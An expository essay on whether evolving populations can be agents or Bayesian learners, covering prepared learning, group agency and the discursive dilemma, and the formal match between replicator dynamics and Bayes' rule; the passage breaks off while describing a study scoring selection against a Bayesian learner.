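# Whether an evolving population can be an agent: selection, learning priors and agency at the population scale

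## What it would mean for a population to be an agent

A population is a set of individuals that reproduce and compete with one another. Natural selection is the change in its make-up over generations that occurs when some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Selection alters bodies, behaviour and what animals learn easily. Some biologists and physicists have noticed that the arithmetic of selection resembles that of learning from evidence, and they describe an evolving population as a learner with something like beliefs. A few treat it as an agent, a thing that acts. Whether either description is true or only useful is a question for the philosophy of biology. It overlaps with an older question about when a group of people can believe or do something that its members do not.

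In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) bred fruit flies for dozens of generations in settings where an unpleasant taste went with a colour or an odour. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals can do without experience, how reliable an association had been for the ancestors affected how well their descendants learned it. Biologists call the general phenomenon prepared learning. Rats show it too, since they associate sickness more readily with an earlier taste than with a light or a sound.

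In a fly population that has evolved to learn quickly that odours signal poison, a newly hatched fly needs only one or two bad meals to learn what other flies learn slowly, even though it has never met the food its ancestors met. Every event that led to this ability happened to individual flies. Some ate the bad food, some avoided it and left more young, and all of them died. It is hard to point to anything else that acted, even if we say that the species has learned something about odours.

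### Selection and fitness

A type is a heritable variant, such as a genotype or an inherited strategy. The fitness of a type is the expected number of offspring per bearer in given conditions. A lineage is an ancestor together with its descendants.

Suppose that half the flies in a population learn quickly from odours and half learn quickly from colours, and that offspring are always the same type as their parent. Odour-learners have 2.2 offspring on average, and colour-learners have 1.8. After one generation the odour-learners make up 55 percent of the population, and after two about 60 percent. The shares have changed because the population now consists of different flies, though no fly has changed type.

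*Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) explains that biologists usually assign fitness to the inherited system that builds individuals, not to the individuals themselves. In the paper's example, a dominant male elephant seal fathers far more pups than other males, so a system that builds aggressive males can out-reproduce one that builds mild males, even though fighting is stressful and some of the fighters die. Because a trait can raise the fitness of the system while harming many of the individuals it builds, it is unclear whose goal fitness would be, if it is anyone's.

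### Bayes' rule

Learning from evidence has a standard arithmetic of its own. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a reasoner should have in a hypothesis H after meeting evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the revised probability. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to one.

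The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha gives an example in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*. An animal forages in a place where there is no predator half of the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. It receives an alarm signal that reliably means "predator" but does not distinguish snakes from leopards. The probability of the alarm is 1 if either predator is present and 0 if neither is, so its overall probability is 1/2. The posterior probability of a snake is therefore (1 × 1/3) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, and that of a leopard is 1/3.

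Climbing a tree is the best response to a snake, and fleeing is the best response to a leopard. Okasha assigns each action a payoff in offspring and compares three inherited policies. An animal that ignores the alarm and keeps foraging averages a payoff of 5. One that flees at every alarm, because fleeing has the least bad worst case, averages 5.67. One that follows the Bayesian policy climbs at every alarm, because climbing has the highest expected payoff given the posteriors, and averages 6.33. Okasha proves that no policy does better than the Bayesian one as long as expected offspring alone determine evolutionary success, a condition he admits does not always hold. The animal need not calculate anything, and biologists who say it "knows" the odds usually mean that it behaves as if it did.

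### Learning from a prior, and selection on priors

In research on human decisions, a prior usually comes from the person's own past or from what other people have told them. Frankenhuis and Walasek point out that in evolutionary models, a prior is a developmental system's adaptation to the environments its lineage has met over evolutionary time, and need not represent psychological knowledge. Members of a species that has always lived among predators may develop defences by default and go without them only when they have strong evidence that their surroundings are safe. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, a theory of the human brain, similarly distinguishes inherited priors, such as infants' attention to faces, from priors that an individual acquires through experience.

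An inherited prior can be the only difference between a quick learner and a slow one. Suppose one type of fly starts life with an 80 percent expectation that a certain odour means poison, and another type with a 20 percent expectation. A fly of each type smells the odour and then tastes something bitter, which has a 90 percent chance of happening if the odour means poison and a 30 percent chance if it does not. If both flies update by Bayes' rule, the first now has a 92 percent expectation that the odour means poison, and the second only 43 percent.

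If the odour does mean poison for most flies most of the time, flies that start with the higher expectation of poison leave more offspring, and their prior becomes more common. The population might contain 55 percent of one prior and 45 percent of the other. These shares have the form of a hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over priors. In an inner loop, a fly revises what it expects of an odour during its lifetime. In an outer loop, over generations, selection changes how many flies start from each expectation. *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (Friston, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same division, in which the organism infers the state of its surroundings using a model whose parameters come from natural selection.

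Selection can also determine whether there is an inner loop at all. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe soapberry bugs, small seed-eating insects, in Oklahoma and Florida. In Oklahoma, storms make the ratio of females to males vary, and males guard a mate when rivals are many and look for new mates when rivals are few. In Florida the ratio is steady, and males always guard to the same degree, even when researchers vary the ratio in the laboratory.

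The outer loop has the same algebra as the inner one. If a type's share of the population replaces the prior and its fitness replaces the likelihood, Bayes' rule gives the type's share in the next generation. Iacovacci (2026) sets out this match in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* before arguing that evolution is better understood in another way. But a statistician's hyperprior expresses the statistician's uncertainty, whereas the 55:45 split among the flies is a head count. Each fly carries a single prior, not the split, so if the split is a belief, it must belong to something other than a fly.

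### Four concepts of agency

Whether that something could be an agent depends on what the word requires. Okasha finds four concepts in use.

A minimal agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A rat is behaving when it moves its paw to a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. On an account that Okasha takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, the difference is whether the immediate cause lies inside the thing. Beating hearts, swimming bacteria and swarming insect colonies all qualify. Species do not, since even "going" extinct is something that happens to a species when all its members die. Populations call for the same caution, because a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share of odour-learners may also be something that happens to the population rather than something it does.

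In artificial intelligence research, an intelligent agent is something that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. This definition includes thermostats, single cells, the vertebrate immune system and virtually every organism. More sophisticated agents learn or pursue a goal, though they do not need a mental picture of the goal.

Economists, by contrast, call an agent rational if its choices are consistent. If an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and its choices meet some similar conditions, we can describe it as maximising a quantity, regardless of how it makes those choices. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this consistency.

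An intentional agent acts because of what it believes, wants and intends. This is the usual concept of an agent in the philosophy of mind, and it excludes most living things. A bacterium swims towards oxygen, for example, but not because it believes the oxygen is there. Philosophers disagree about which animals other than humans qualify, if any do.

A workable definition of agency for populations sets a standard between a thermostat and a person. It defines an agent as a system that has states that track the world, has goals, and produces outputs that depend on both. This is close to the conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed, which *Instrumental Robots* applies to machines. Those conditions are representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two do not match. The definition is loose enough that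 a population could meet it without having a mind, but it still excludes a heap of sand.

### Agency as a fact and as a useful description

Okasha also distinguishes the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that treating them as agents helps biologists understand how they evolved. Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, illustrates the second claim with a cactus. A biologist can make sense of the spines by treating the plant as an agent whose goal is survival and the spines as its strategy against herbivores, even though a cactus has no psychology. Similarly, one can explain why a female rat kills a malformed pup by saying that she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it.

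The two claims depend on different evidence. The claim that organisms are agents is about what they do now, so if true, it would apply equally to organisms assembled in a laboratory. The as-if claim would not apply to them, because it is about evolutionary history. An as-if description that works well is therefore weak support for the stronger claim, as the cactus shows, and the same caution applies to populations.

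### Members, lineages, populations and selection

Calling evolution a learner or an agent can mean several things. In the fly case, these meanings differ as follows.

| Candidate | In the fly case | What changes | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | one fly | what it expects of an odour | a lifetime |
| Lineage | one ancestral fly and its descendants | the prior that descendants inherit, when mutation alters it | generations |
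| Population | all the competing flies | the shares of the types | generations |
| Process of selection | the difference in reproduction between types | nothing of its own, since it is itself a change in shares | as long as types differ in fitness |

It is easy to confuse what a population does with what its members do. Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, models organisms that reproduce in proportion to the energy they can turn into work. Each organism's way of extracting energy would be the best one if the states of the environment had certain probabilities, which Lloyd calls implicit probabilities. He concludes that the population as a whole performs Bayesian inference. He writes in the abstract that the organisms assign the probabilities, but in the derivation that the population does. In the equations, each set of implicit probabilities stays fixed,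 and Bayes' rule changes only the fraction of the population that has each set, so no organism revises anything. The population has a prediction in the sense that one can average the members' predictions, giving more weight to the more common ones. It would take a further argument to show that this average is a belief the population holds.

A lineage also differs from a small population, because it can die out while the population around it flourishes, and its members may live centuries apart. Okasha distinguishes agential talk about evolved things (his type 1) from agential talk about the process of selection itself (type 2), which he thinks often misleads. In the preprint *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, Gómez-Sena is willing to call evolution a search but adds that it has no goal and that nothing in it represents the problem.

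### Five questions for any case

We can apply these distinctions to a particular case by asking five questions. A single fly is a good first case because the questions are easy to answer.

In the fly, the state of its odour receptors and the associations it has formed track the world. In a population, the obvious candidate is the share of each type. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, suggest that these frequencies encode regularities of a changing environment in a way that predicts future environments. Correlation alone is not enough for tracking, though. A footprint carries information about a foot but does not track it in this sense, because nothing goes on to use the information.

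To be an agent, a population would need a goal. A fly on bad food moves off, so there is a state that counts as failure and a response that corrects it. The goal of a population as a whole would have to be something other than fitness, perhaps its own persistence, because fitness belongs to types, and a larger share for one type means a smaller share for its rivals.

*Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* lists criteria for an agent, which must have a clear inside and outside, be the source of its activity, and act by its own norms. By these criteria, a fly walking away from an odour counts as acting. Births, deaths and migrations are things that the members of a population do or undergo. To find an action of the population itself, one would look for an output that depends on the population's own state and not only on what each member would have done anyway.

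Unlike a fly, a population has no body to hold it together as one system. *Mind Everywhere* treats agency in a collection as a matter of degree and requires the parts to be integrated well enough to achieve goals that differ in scale from their own. Okasha requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that a thing's traits evolved because they serve a single overall goal. Wilson objects that human beings are agents despite a good deal of inner conflict, so the condition can hardly be all-or-nothing. Competition between individuals makes even a lenient version of the condition harder for a population to meet.

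The last question is what the population-level description explains that facts about the members do not. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda makes explanatory indispensability one of two requirements for any scientifically respectable account of agency. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne doubt that current biology supports agency-based explanations of organisms, let alone of anything larger. Steven Frank writes in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) that the analogy between selection and Bayesian updating, as it stands, offers "little more than a match of labels". The flies illustrate his point, since we can calculate the rise from 50 percent to 55 and then to 60 by counting offspring, without mentioning beliefs. Calling the population a believer is informative only if it allows some prediction or explanation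 that a list of the types, their numbers and their offspring would not.

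## A committee that votes: when a human group has beliefs of its own

The most detailed argument that a group can have beliefs of its own concerns small committees that vote. It starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) illustrates the puzzle with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury (P) and the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care (Q).

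| | P: negligence caused the injury | Q: there was a duty of care | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three judges holds consistent views, but the majority views contradict one another. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two reject "P and Q". This can happen because A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and only A accepts both.

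The defendant goes free if the court votes directly on liability, but is liable if the court votes on P and Q separately and derives the verdict from the results. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. In one of his examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Each of them doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each claim has majority support.

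A group cannot avoid the problem by voting on one question at a time, because its earlier decisions constrain its later ones. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to spend more on other things. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to spend more elsewhere, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up, but if the party keeps following the majority, it will promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

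### Why a consistent group seems to need its own attitudes

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they consider four requirements on any rule that turns members' judgments into a group's judgments. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, restate them:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each member's judgments are complete and consistent.
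- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** every member's judgments have equal weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all four when the propositions are connected as they are in court. The case of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, and that a number that is enough for one proposition is enough for any other, including a denial. If two acceptances are enough, the court accepts P, Q, and that P and Q are not both true, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the court does not accept P, so to be complete it must accept not-P, which only C accepts. One acceptance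 is therefore enough, and the court must also accept "P and Q", which only A accepts. It then holds that P is false and that P and Q are both true, which is also a contradiction.

A group must therefore give up at least one requirement. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be placed in a single order, with the supporters of each proposition on one side and its opponents on the other, but List and Pettit think a group cannot count on this. They are unwilling to let a group contradict itself or leave important questions open, because it could then hardly act. A group could give up anonymity by obeying a dictator, but its views would then just be the dictator's. List and Pettit conclude that the best option is to drop systematicity.

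The court does this under the premise-based procedure, in which it votes on P and on Q and derives its verdict on liability from the results. Suppose it has found the defendant liable in this way, and C then comes to believe that the negligence did cause the injury but that there was no duty of care. A still accepts liability, and B and C still reject it. But only A now accepts Q, so the court rejects Q and must reverse its verdict, even though no judge has changed their mind about liability.

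In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls this relation holistic supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The court's verdict supervenes on everything the judges think about the case, but not on what they think about liability alone. List compares this to the relation between mind and brain, on the view that the brain fixes the mind although the mind cannot be reduced to the brain. List and Pettit infer that a group that reliably stays consistent needs some attitudes that are not a simple function of its members' attitudes on the same question. They think we should regard such a group as an agent in its own right.

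### What a group agent needs

A court that reaches an odd verdict is an agent only if it has beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them, the three conditions that List and Pettit set for any agent. A group agent meets these conditions through its members' contributions. On this account, a belief is any state whose role in the system is to represent how things are, whether it consists of neurons or meeting minutes. List accepts that dogs, chimpanzees and perhaps thermostats meet the conditions too.

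An agent must also be reasonably rational. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* sets out the three standards that List and Pettit use. The attitude-to-fact standard requires a group to make its beliefs true as far as possible by responding to evidence. The attitude-to-attitude standard requires its beliefs and desires to be consistent with each other. The attitude-to-action standard requires people who can act on the group's behalf. A court that ignored all testimony would fail the attitude-to-fact standard even if it never contradicted itself.

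List argues that these standards matter especially for groups. We have good reason to think a human being is an agent, so we still treat one who behaves irrationally as an agent. With a group, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that it is an agent. A stampede, which List compares to an avalanche, is a by-product of many individuals running. It would be a mistake to call it an irrational agent, even though it can be disastrous for everyone in it.

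Pettit distinguishes integrates from aggregates. An integrate has a shared purpose, forms judgments and intentions in pursuit of it, and "collectivizes reason", keeping those judgments consistent at the level of the group and over time. The party in his example would count as an integrate if it let its promises of March and June determine what it could promise in September. Many collections are not integrates because they have no shared purpose. Pettit's examples are the pedestrians on a street, the residents of a postal area and people with even telephone numbers. Speakers of a language and members of an internet chat group influence each other, but they need not do anything in common. A well-organised group can also fail to be an integrate if its members agree to treat the majority's view as the group's and then let the group's views contradict each other.

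Pettit admits that a group agent is unusual. It has no senses or memory of its own, although it can endorse what its members see and remember. Its judgments are yes or no rather than matters of degree, and they usually cover only the narrow range of subjects relevant to its purpose. Pettit (2023) later distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, a capacity for commitment, and two that concern authorising and constructing a voice for the group. His picture of a group agent therefore remains close to an organisation that can speak for itself.

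### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

People sometimes say that a group believes something without meaning that the group is an agent. List thinks that ordinary speech and social science conflate three kinds of collective attitude, which commit a speaker to very different claims.

| Kind | What it is | Must it be consistent? | Does it imply a group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | a summary of members' attitudes, such as a majority or an average | no, though it may be | no |
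| Common | an attitude that every member holds, with shared awareness that everyone holds it | only as far as the members are | no |
| Corporate | an attitude of the group as an agent | yes, for the most part | yes |

There is no fact about what an electorate believes "in aggregate" until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' attitudes, such as taking the majority or the median. The aggregate attitude may be useful only to an observer, and the people it describes need not think of themselves as a group. For example, we can say that a generation of teenagers likes a website even if they otherwise have only their dates of birth in common.

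An aggregate attitude can still look much like the belief of a rational agent. List's example is the Iowa market in bets on American presidential elections, where a bet on a candidate pays one dollar if that candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who cares only about expected winnings and thinks the candidate has a 60 percent chance will pay up to 60 cents, so we can read the price as the market's degree of belief. The prices also tend to be consistent. If bets for and against a proposition together cost less than a dollar, traders can buy both and make a certain profit, an opportunity that should disappear once the market settles. This consistency is a by-product of the traders' incentives, and List does not infer from it that the market is an agent.

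A common attitude has more effect within the group. Each member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. A banknote keeps its value because of common beliefs, and a crowd may turn against a hated government only when each person knows that the others hate it too. This doesn't require a group mind, because a common attitude consists entirely of what individuals think about the matter and about each other.

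Corporate attitudes can differ from both. A state may act on something that its intelligence service has discovered and that most of its citizens have never thought about. Anyone who says that the state believes it, in the corporate sense, is saying that the belief guides what the state does, and so accepts that the state is an agent.

### Whether strategic voting undermines the explanation

Moen objects that voters often have reasons not to vote honestly. In the court, B thinks that the negligence caused the injury but does not want the defendant held liable. Under the premise-based procedure, B can prevent liability by voting against P. Only A then supports P, and the court denies both P and liability. If the evidence for P is good, the court now has a false belief that we could have predicted from what B wanted, but not by treating the court as a rational agent that weighs evidence.

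In Moen's example, all three members of a party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them deny that, if this is true, the party should support cutting emissions. To make sure the party does not support cuts, these two also vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies something that every member believes. Their lie is not needed with these votes, because a majority already rejects the link between the science and the policy, but it guards against other members changing their minds or having lied about how they will vote.

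For Moen, this matters because of how List and Pettit justify talk of group agents. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so best explains and predicts its behaviour. If we regularly have to look at the members' plans to understand what a group does, then by that test the group is a collection of agents and not an agent itself.

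List and Pettit anticipated the problem and say that a group should have a structure in which no member can gain by voting dishonestly. This is possible when the group judges each proposition independently and extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. But a group that follows the premise-based procedure gives up independence to stay consistent, so it cannot in general rely on this protection. List and Pettit therefore also suggest changing what members care about, for instance by fostering a culture in which people are esteemed for honest judgments. Moen replies that this saves group agency only under ideal conditions, whereas List and Pettit wanted an account that works for real people who behave strategically.

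Individuals also deny inconvenient facts, so one could ask whether they are any better than groups. Moen imagines Linda, who rejects climate science because she does not want to consume less. He answers that, unlike a party, Linda does not contain smaller agents whose plans explain her denial. He does not claim that treating groups as agents never works. His cases are invented, and how often real groups behave like them is an empirical question. The objection is most serious for groups whose members care about the outcome and can foresee how their votes will affect it, which is true of many committees.

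### Whether the group's judgments really resist reduction

Alexander and Morley accept the mathematics of the impossibility result but dispute its use. They argue that the four requirements do not accurately describe how groups in general form judgments, and are not standards that groups in general should meet. Many firms, states and churches, for example, do not give every member equal weight. Alexander and Morley also examine how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments, and argue that each requirement can fail for reasons that are easy to understand by looking at individuals.

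They mainly dispute the inference from a failure of systematicity to the claim that a group is irreducible. A group is easier to explain if its judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, but a group without this property may still be explicable through its members. For example, nobody could predict the court's reversal from the judges' views on liability alone, but anyone who knew all nine entries in the table, the procedure and C's change of mind could easily work it out.

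List and Pettit can reply that they never denied this kind of dependence. They say the autonomy of group agents is epistemological rather than ontological, meaning that it concerns how we can understand a group, not what the group consists of. We have little chance of keeping track of every member of a large organisation, so we do better to ask what the organisation believes and wants. Alexander and Morley find this claim uninteresting if it means only that tracking the members would take too long, because "irreducible" normally means more than "hard to reduce". They allow that irreducible group agents are conceivable, but they see little evidence of actual ones and put the burden of proof on those who believe in them. They seem to be right about the court, where asking what the group believes and wants saves almost no effort. The case for group-level explanation has to come from groups where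 asking this lets people predict something they could not practically predict otherwise.

Another kind of reduction starts with people acting together. When two people carry a piano downstairs, they in some sense share one intention. Michael Bratman, whose view Pettit summarises, analyses a shared intention as a set of interlocking intentions that each belong to one person. You and I each intend that we carry the piano, partly because the other does, and we are both aware of all this and aware that we are aware of it. Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, holds that joint action creates a "plural subject" that has the intention. List sees no need to posit a new subject whenever people act together, since common attitudes seem to explain how they coordinate.

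Pettit objects to stopping there because interlocking intentions do not guarantee rational unity. The members of his party could share the intention to govern, be fully aware of each other's intentions, and still adopt a budget that does not add up. He suggests that something like the reductive account of how groups come to share a purpose is correct, but he thinks that people who act together become an agent only through a further step, imposing consistency on the group as a whole. The reductive account is therefore enough for the piano example, and the disagreement is about courts, parties and firms.

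### Consciousness and moral status

Even if a court or a company is an agent, it may not have any experiences. List's definition of agency does not require consciousness, and he notes that it also leaves open an agent's normative status, such as what rights it has. A thermostat that counted as an agent in a trivial sense would not thereby have experiences or deserve protection. Pettit goes further than List in calling integrated groups institutional persons, but he says this is compatible with denying any form of collective consciousness.

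The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested that some groups, including the United States, might be conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts combine information into a whole. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information in the required way. It adds that any group experience would probably differ greatly from the experiences of the members.

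Both sides accept that the group is an agent and treat its consciousness as a further question, which they try to answer by looking at how the group combines information. List then argues that group agents' lack of consciousness has a consequence for their normative status. Responsibility is a separate question from both agency and consciousness. Moen doubts that groups are agents in any useful sense but does not deny that we may be right to hold some of them responsible for what they do.

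### What this standard demands of a population

A population of flies does not need to hold meetings to be an agent. A court would still derive its verdict from its judgments on P and Q if a machine counted the ballots and applied the rule. Moen's worry about strategic voting does not apply here either, because a fly cannot misreport what it expects of an odour in order to influence the population.

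An evolving population may have no need to restore consistency, which is where the argument for group minds starts. If flies that start with an 80 percent expectation of poison and flies that start with 20 percent are equally common, the average is 50 percent that the odour means poison and 50 percent that it does not. Averages of consistent probabilities, unlike majorities of consistent votes, are always consistent with each other. So nothing pushes the population towards an expectation that differs from a summary of its members' expectations. On List's classification the average is an aggregate attitude, and its consistency is no better evidence of an agent than the consistency of market prices.

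For the population to have a corporate attitude, some state of the whole population would have to guide what the population does, as the court's judgments on P and Q guide its verdict. It would not be enough for selection on one trait to alter another. If flies inherit the ability to learn about colours together with a high expectation of poison from an odour, selection for learning about colours will raise the average expectation of poison, but this is still just an average of individual flies' expectations.

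It is also unclear what would make a state of the population represent anything. Some philosophers hold that a state represents something only if natural selection or training gave it that role. Pettit can set this requirement aside for committees because their judgments get their meaning from the words members use to express them, but a population doesn't express its states in words. Selection may well have given a fly's odour receptors the role of detecting poison, but that is a role within the individual fly. If 55 percent of the flies are odour-learners, that share would presumably have a role of its own only if some process had favoured whole populations because of their share of odour-learners.

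## A population of competing types: whether shares can be beliefs

The case for treating an evolving population as a learner with beliefs usually starts from one equation, which biologists call the discrete replicator equation. It gives a type's next share, x′, from its present share x, its fitness f and the mean fitness F of the whole population:

x′ = x × f / F

Bayes' rule, with its terms in the same order, is

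P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| present share, x | prior, P(H) | the weight before the update |
| fitness, f | likelihood, P(E given H) | the factor that multiplies the weight |
| mean fitness, F | overall probability of the evidence, P(E) | makes the new weights add up to one |
| next share, x′ | posterior, P(H given E) | the weight after the update |

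Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to the mean fitness, 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 gives new shares of about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, so the rarest type has become the most common in one generation. If the fitnesses stay the same, that type's share rises to about 0.65 in the next generation.

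Suppose a reasoner gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then sees evidence that has probability 0.25, 0.5 and 1 under them, respectively. The reasoner would arrive at the same numbers. These likelihoods are the three fitnesses divided by 4, since a probability cannot be greater than 1. Dividing by 4 does not change the result because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

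### Claims for the match

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) examines what Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis under consideration is false. Shalizi found his results by thinking of hypotheses as competing replicators. He calls Bayesian updating an "extra simple case" of the replicator equation, because the fitness of a hypothesis does not depend on how probable its rivals are. In biological terms, it is selection without new variation in a fluctuating environment. Bayesian learning is therefore a kind of selection, but it does not follow that all selection is a kind of learning.

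Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, found the same match independently and thinks it is more than a formal coincidence. His reason comes from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space with distances between them. Some mixtures of types are evolutionarily stable, meaning that selection restores them after a small disturbance. Harper proves that when a population is near such a mixture, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) shrinks with every generation. The population approaches the stable mixture much as a successful Bayesian's probabilities approach the true distribution.

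But Harper adds that this geometry requires "no biological assumptions". He regards some famous theorems about selection as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution. If he is right, the geometry cannot show that populations have beliefs, because it applies to any set of shares that changes in this way.

In *Evolution in Mind*, Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths call the two equations "isomorphic" and apply the match to psychology. Their populations consist of memories or ideas inside one person. In their account of visual memory, many small units each store a guess about what the person saw. The guesses copy and replace one another, and a version with 48 units reproduces how people forget objects over several seconds. Treating the proportions as degrees of belief is natural here because the population is part of a mind that uses it. Suchow and colleagues also suggest the match could help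 explain how societies accumulate knowledge, but they do not develop the idea.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives a reason to expect such matches to be common. He starts with the Price equation, a general formula for how an average changes, and derives a law that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method for finding the best value of a function, and most of the algorithms that train neural networks. He says the law is a mathematical structure, which he gets by dividing change into parts, and "not an empirical hypothesis." The law covers Newton's method even though that method adjusts a single set of numbers and involves no population, so having the same form as Bayes' rule is weak evidence that something has beliefs.

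### Where the match breaks down

The match is exact for a very large population that reproduces asexually without mutation, when the fitness of each type depends only on the environment. In many populations, fitness also depends on the shares of the other types (frequency dependence). The Hawk-Dove game is a standard example. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses a version in which two doves that meet over food get 1 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and leaves it nothing, and two hawks injure each other. Suppose that each injured hawk loses 1 and that every animal gets another 2 from elsewhere. When a quarter of the animals are hawks, hawks average 3.25 and doves 2.75, so hawks spread. When three quarters are hawks, hawks average 1.75 and doves 2.25, so hawks decline.

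A reasoner who updated like this would count an observation in favour of a hypothesis while they doubted it, and against the same hypothesis once they were fairly confident. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, notes that Bayes' rule keeps its form if the likelihood is defined to depend on the whole previous distribution. In ordinary Bayesian inference, though, what a hypothesis implies about the evidence does not depend on how many people believe it. Frequency dependence also makes Harper's comparison of a stable mixture to the truth harder to draw. With these payoffs the population settles at half hawks because of how hawks and doves treat each other, not because it has discovered a fact about its surroundings. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the shares may never settle.

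Mutation changes the equation because some offspring differ in type from their parents. If a tenth of each type's offspring in the three-type example mutate, split equally between the other two types, the new shares are about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41. Akyıldız shows that this matches the calculation of a Bayesian who thinks the truth may change between observations. The mutation rate corresponds to how often the Bayesian assumes the truth changes.

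He argues that evolution is therefore more like tracking than learning, because in calculations of this kind the weight of old evidence usually shrinks exponentially, so the population would mostly reflect recent conditions. Mutation does help a learner in one way. Without it, a type that has died out can never return, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. But a mutation rate is not an estimate of how fast the environment changes, and the two may be very different.

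Sexual reproduction can also change the shares in ways that Bayes' rule would not. Shalizi leaves sex out of his comparison, and Suchow and colleagues note that selection strictly optimises only when organisms have one copy of each gene, a single gene matters and nothing mutates. Suppose organisms have one copy of each of two genes, half are AB and half are ab, and all are equally fit. They mate at random, and each offspring takes each gene from either parent with equal probability. In the next generation, AB and ab make up 37.5 percent each, and the new combinations Ab and aB make up 12.5 percent each. Bayes' rule would leave the shares unchanged because the fitnesses are equal. If the shares were beliefs, a quarter of the confidence would have moved to two new hypotheses without any evidence.

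In a finite population, the shares also drift by chance. In the Wright-Fisher model, a new generation of the same size replaces the old one, and each newcomer copies a random member of the old generation. Even if all types are equally fit, so that there is nothing to learn, one eventually takes over, and the population then looks like a reasoner who has become certain.

Suchow and colleagues' account of memory suggests a more favourable view of drift. Statisticians often approximate a posterior with a particle filter, a limited set of guesses. The filter weights each guess by how well it predicts the latest data, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. This procedure is formally equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model with selection, so drift could count as sampling error and the population as a rough Bayesian. But sampling error is defined only relative to what the sample is supposed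 to estimate, which in a particle filter is decided by the statistician.

### Selection scored against a Bayesian learner

Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, used the Moran model to measure how well selection learns. At each step of the model, one member of the population reproduces, with a probability that depends on its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member. In their main example, a population of 1,000 starts with equal numbers of two types, A and B. A is twice as fit as B, and the task is to distinguish this from the opposite case, in which B is twice as fit as A. The researchers treat A's share as the population's confidence that A is fitter, and they count the population as wrong when A is not in the majority.

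The competing learner stores an explicit probability for each of the two cases and updates both by Bayes' rule. Before each step, it may also set the population to the mixture that will make the next birth and death most informative. As it becomes confident, it settles on 734 members of type A.

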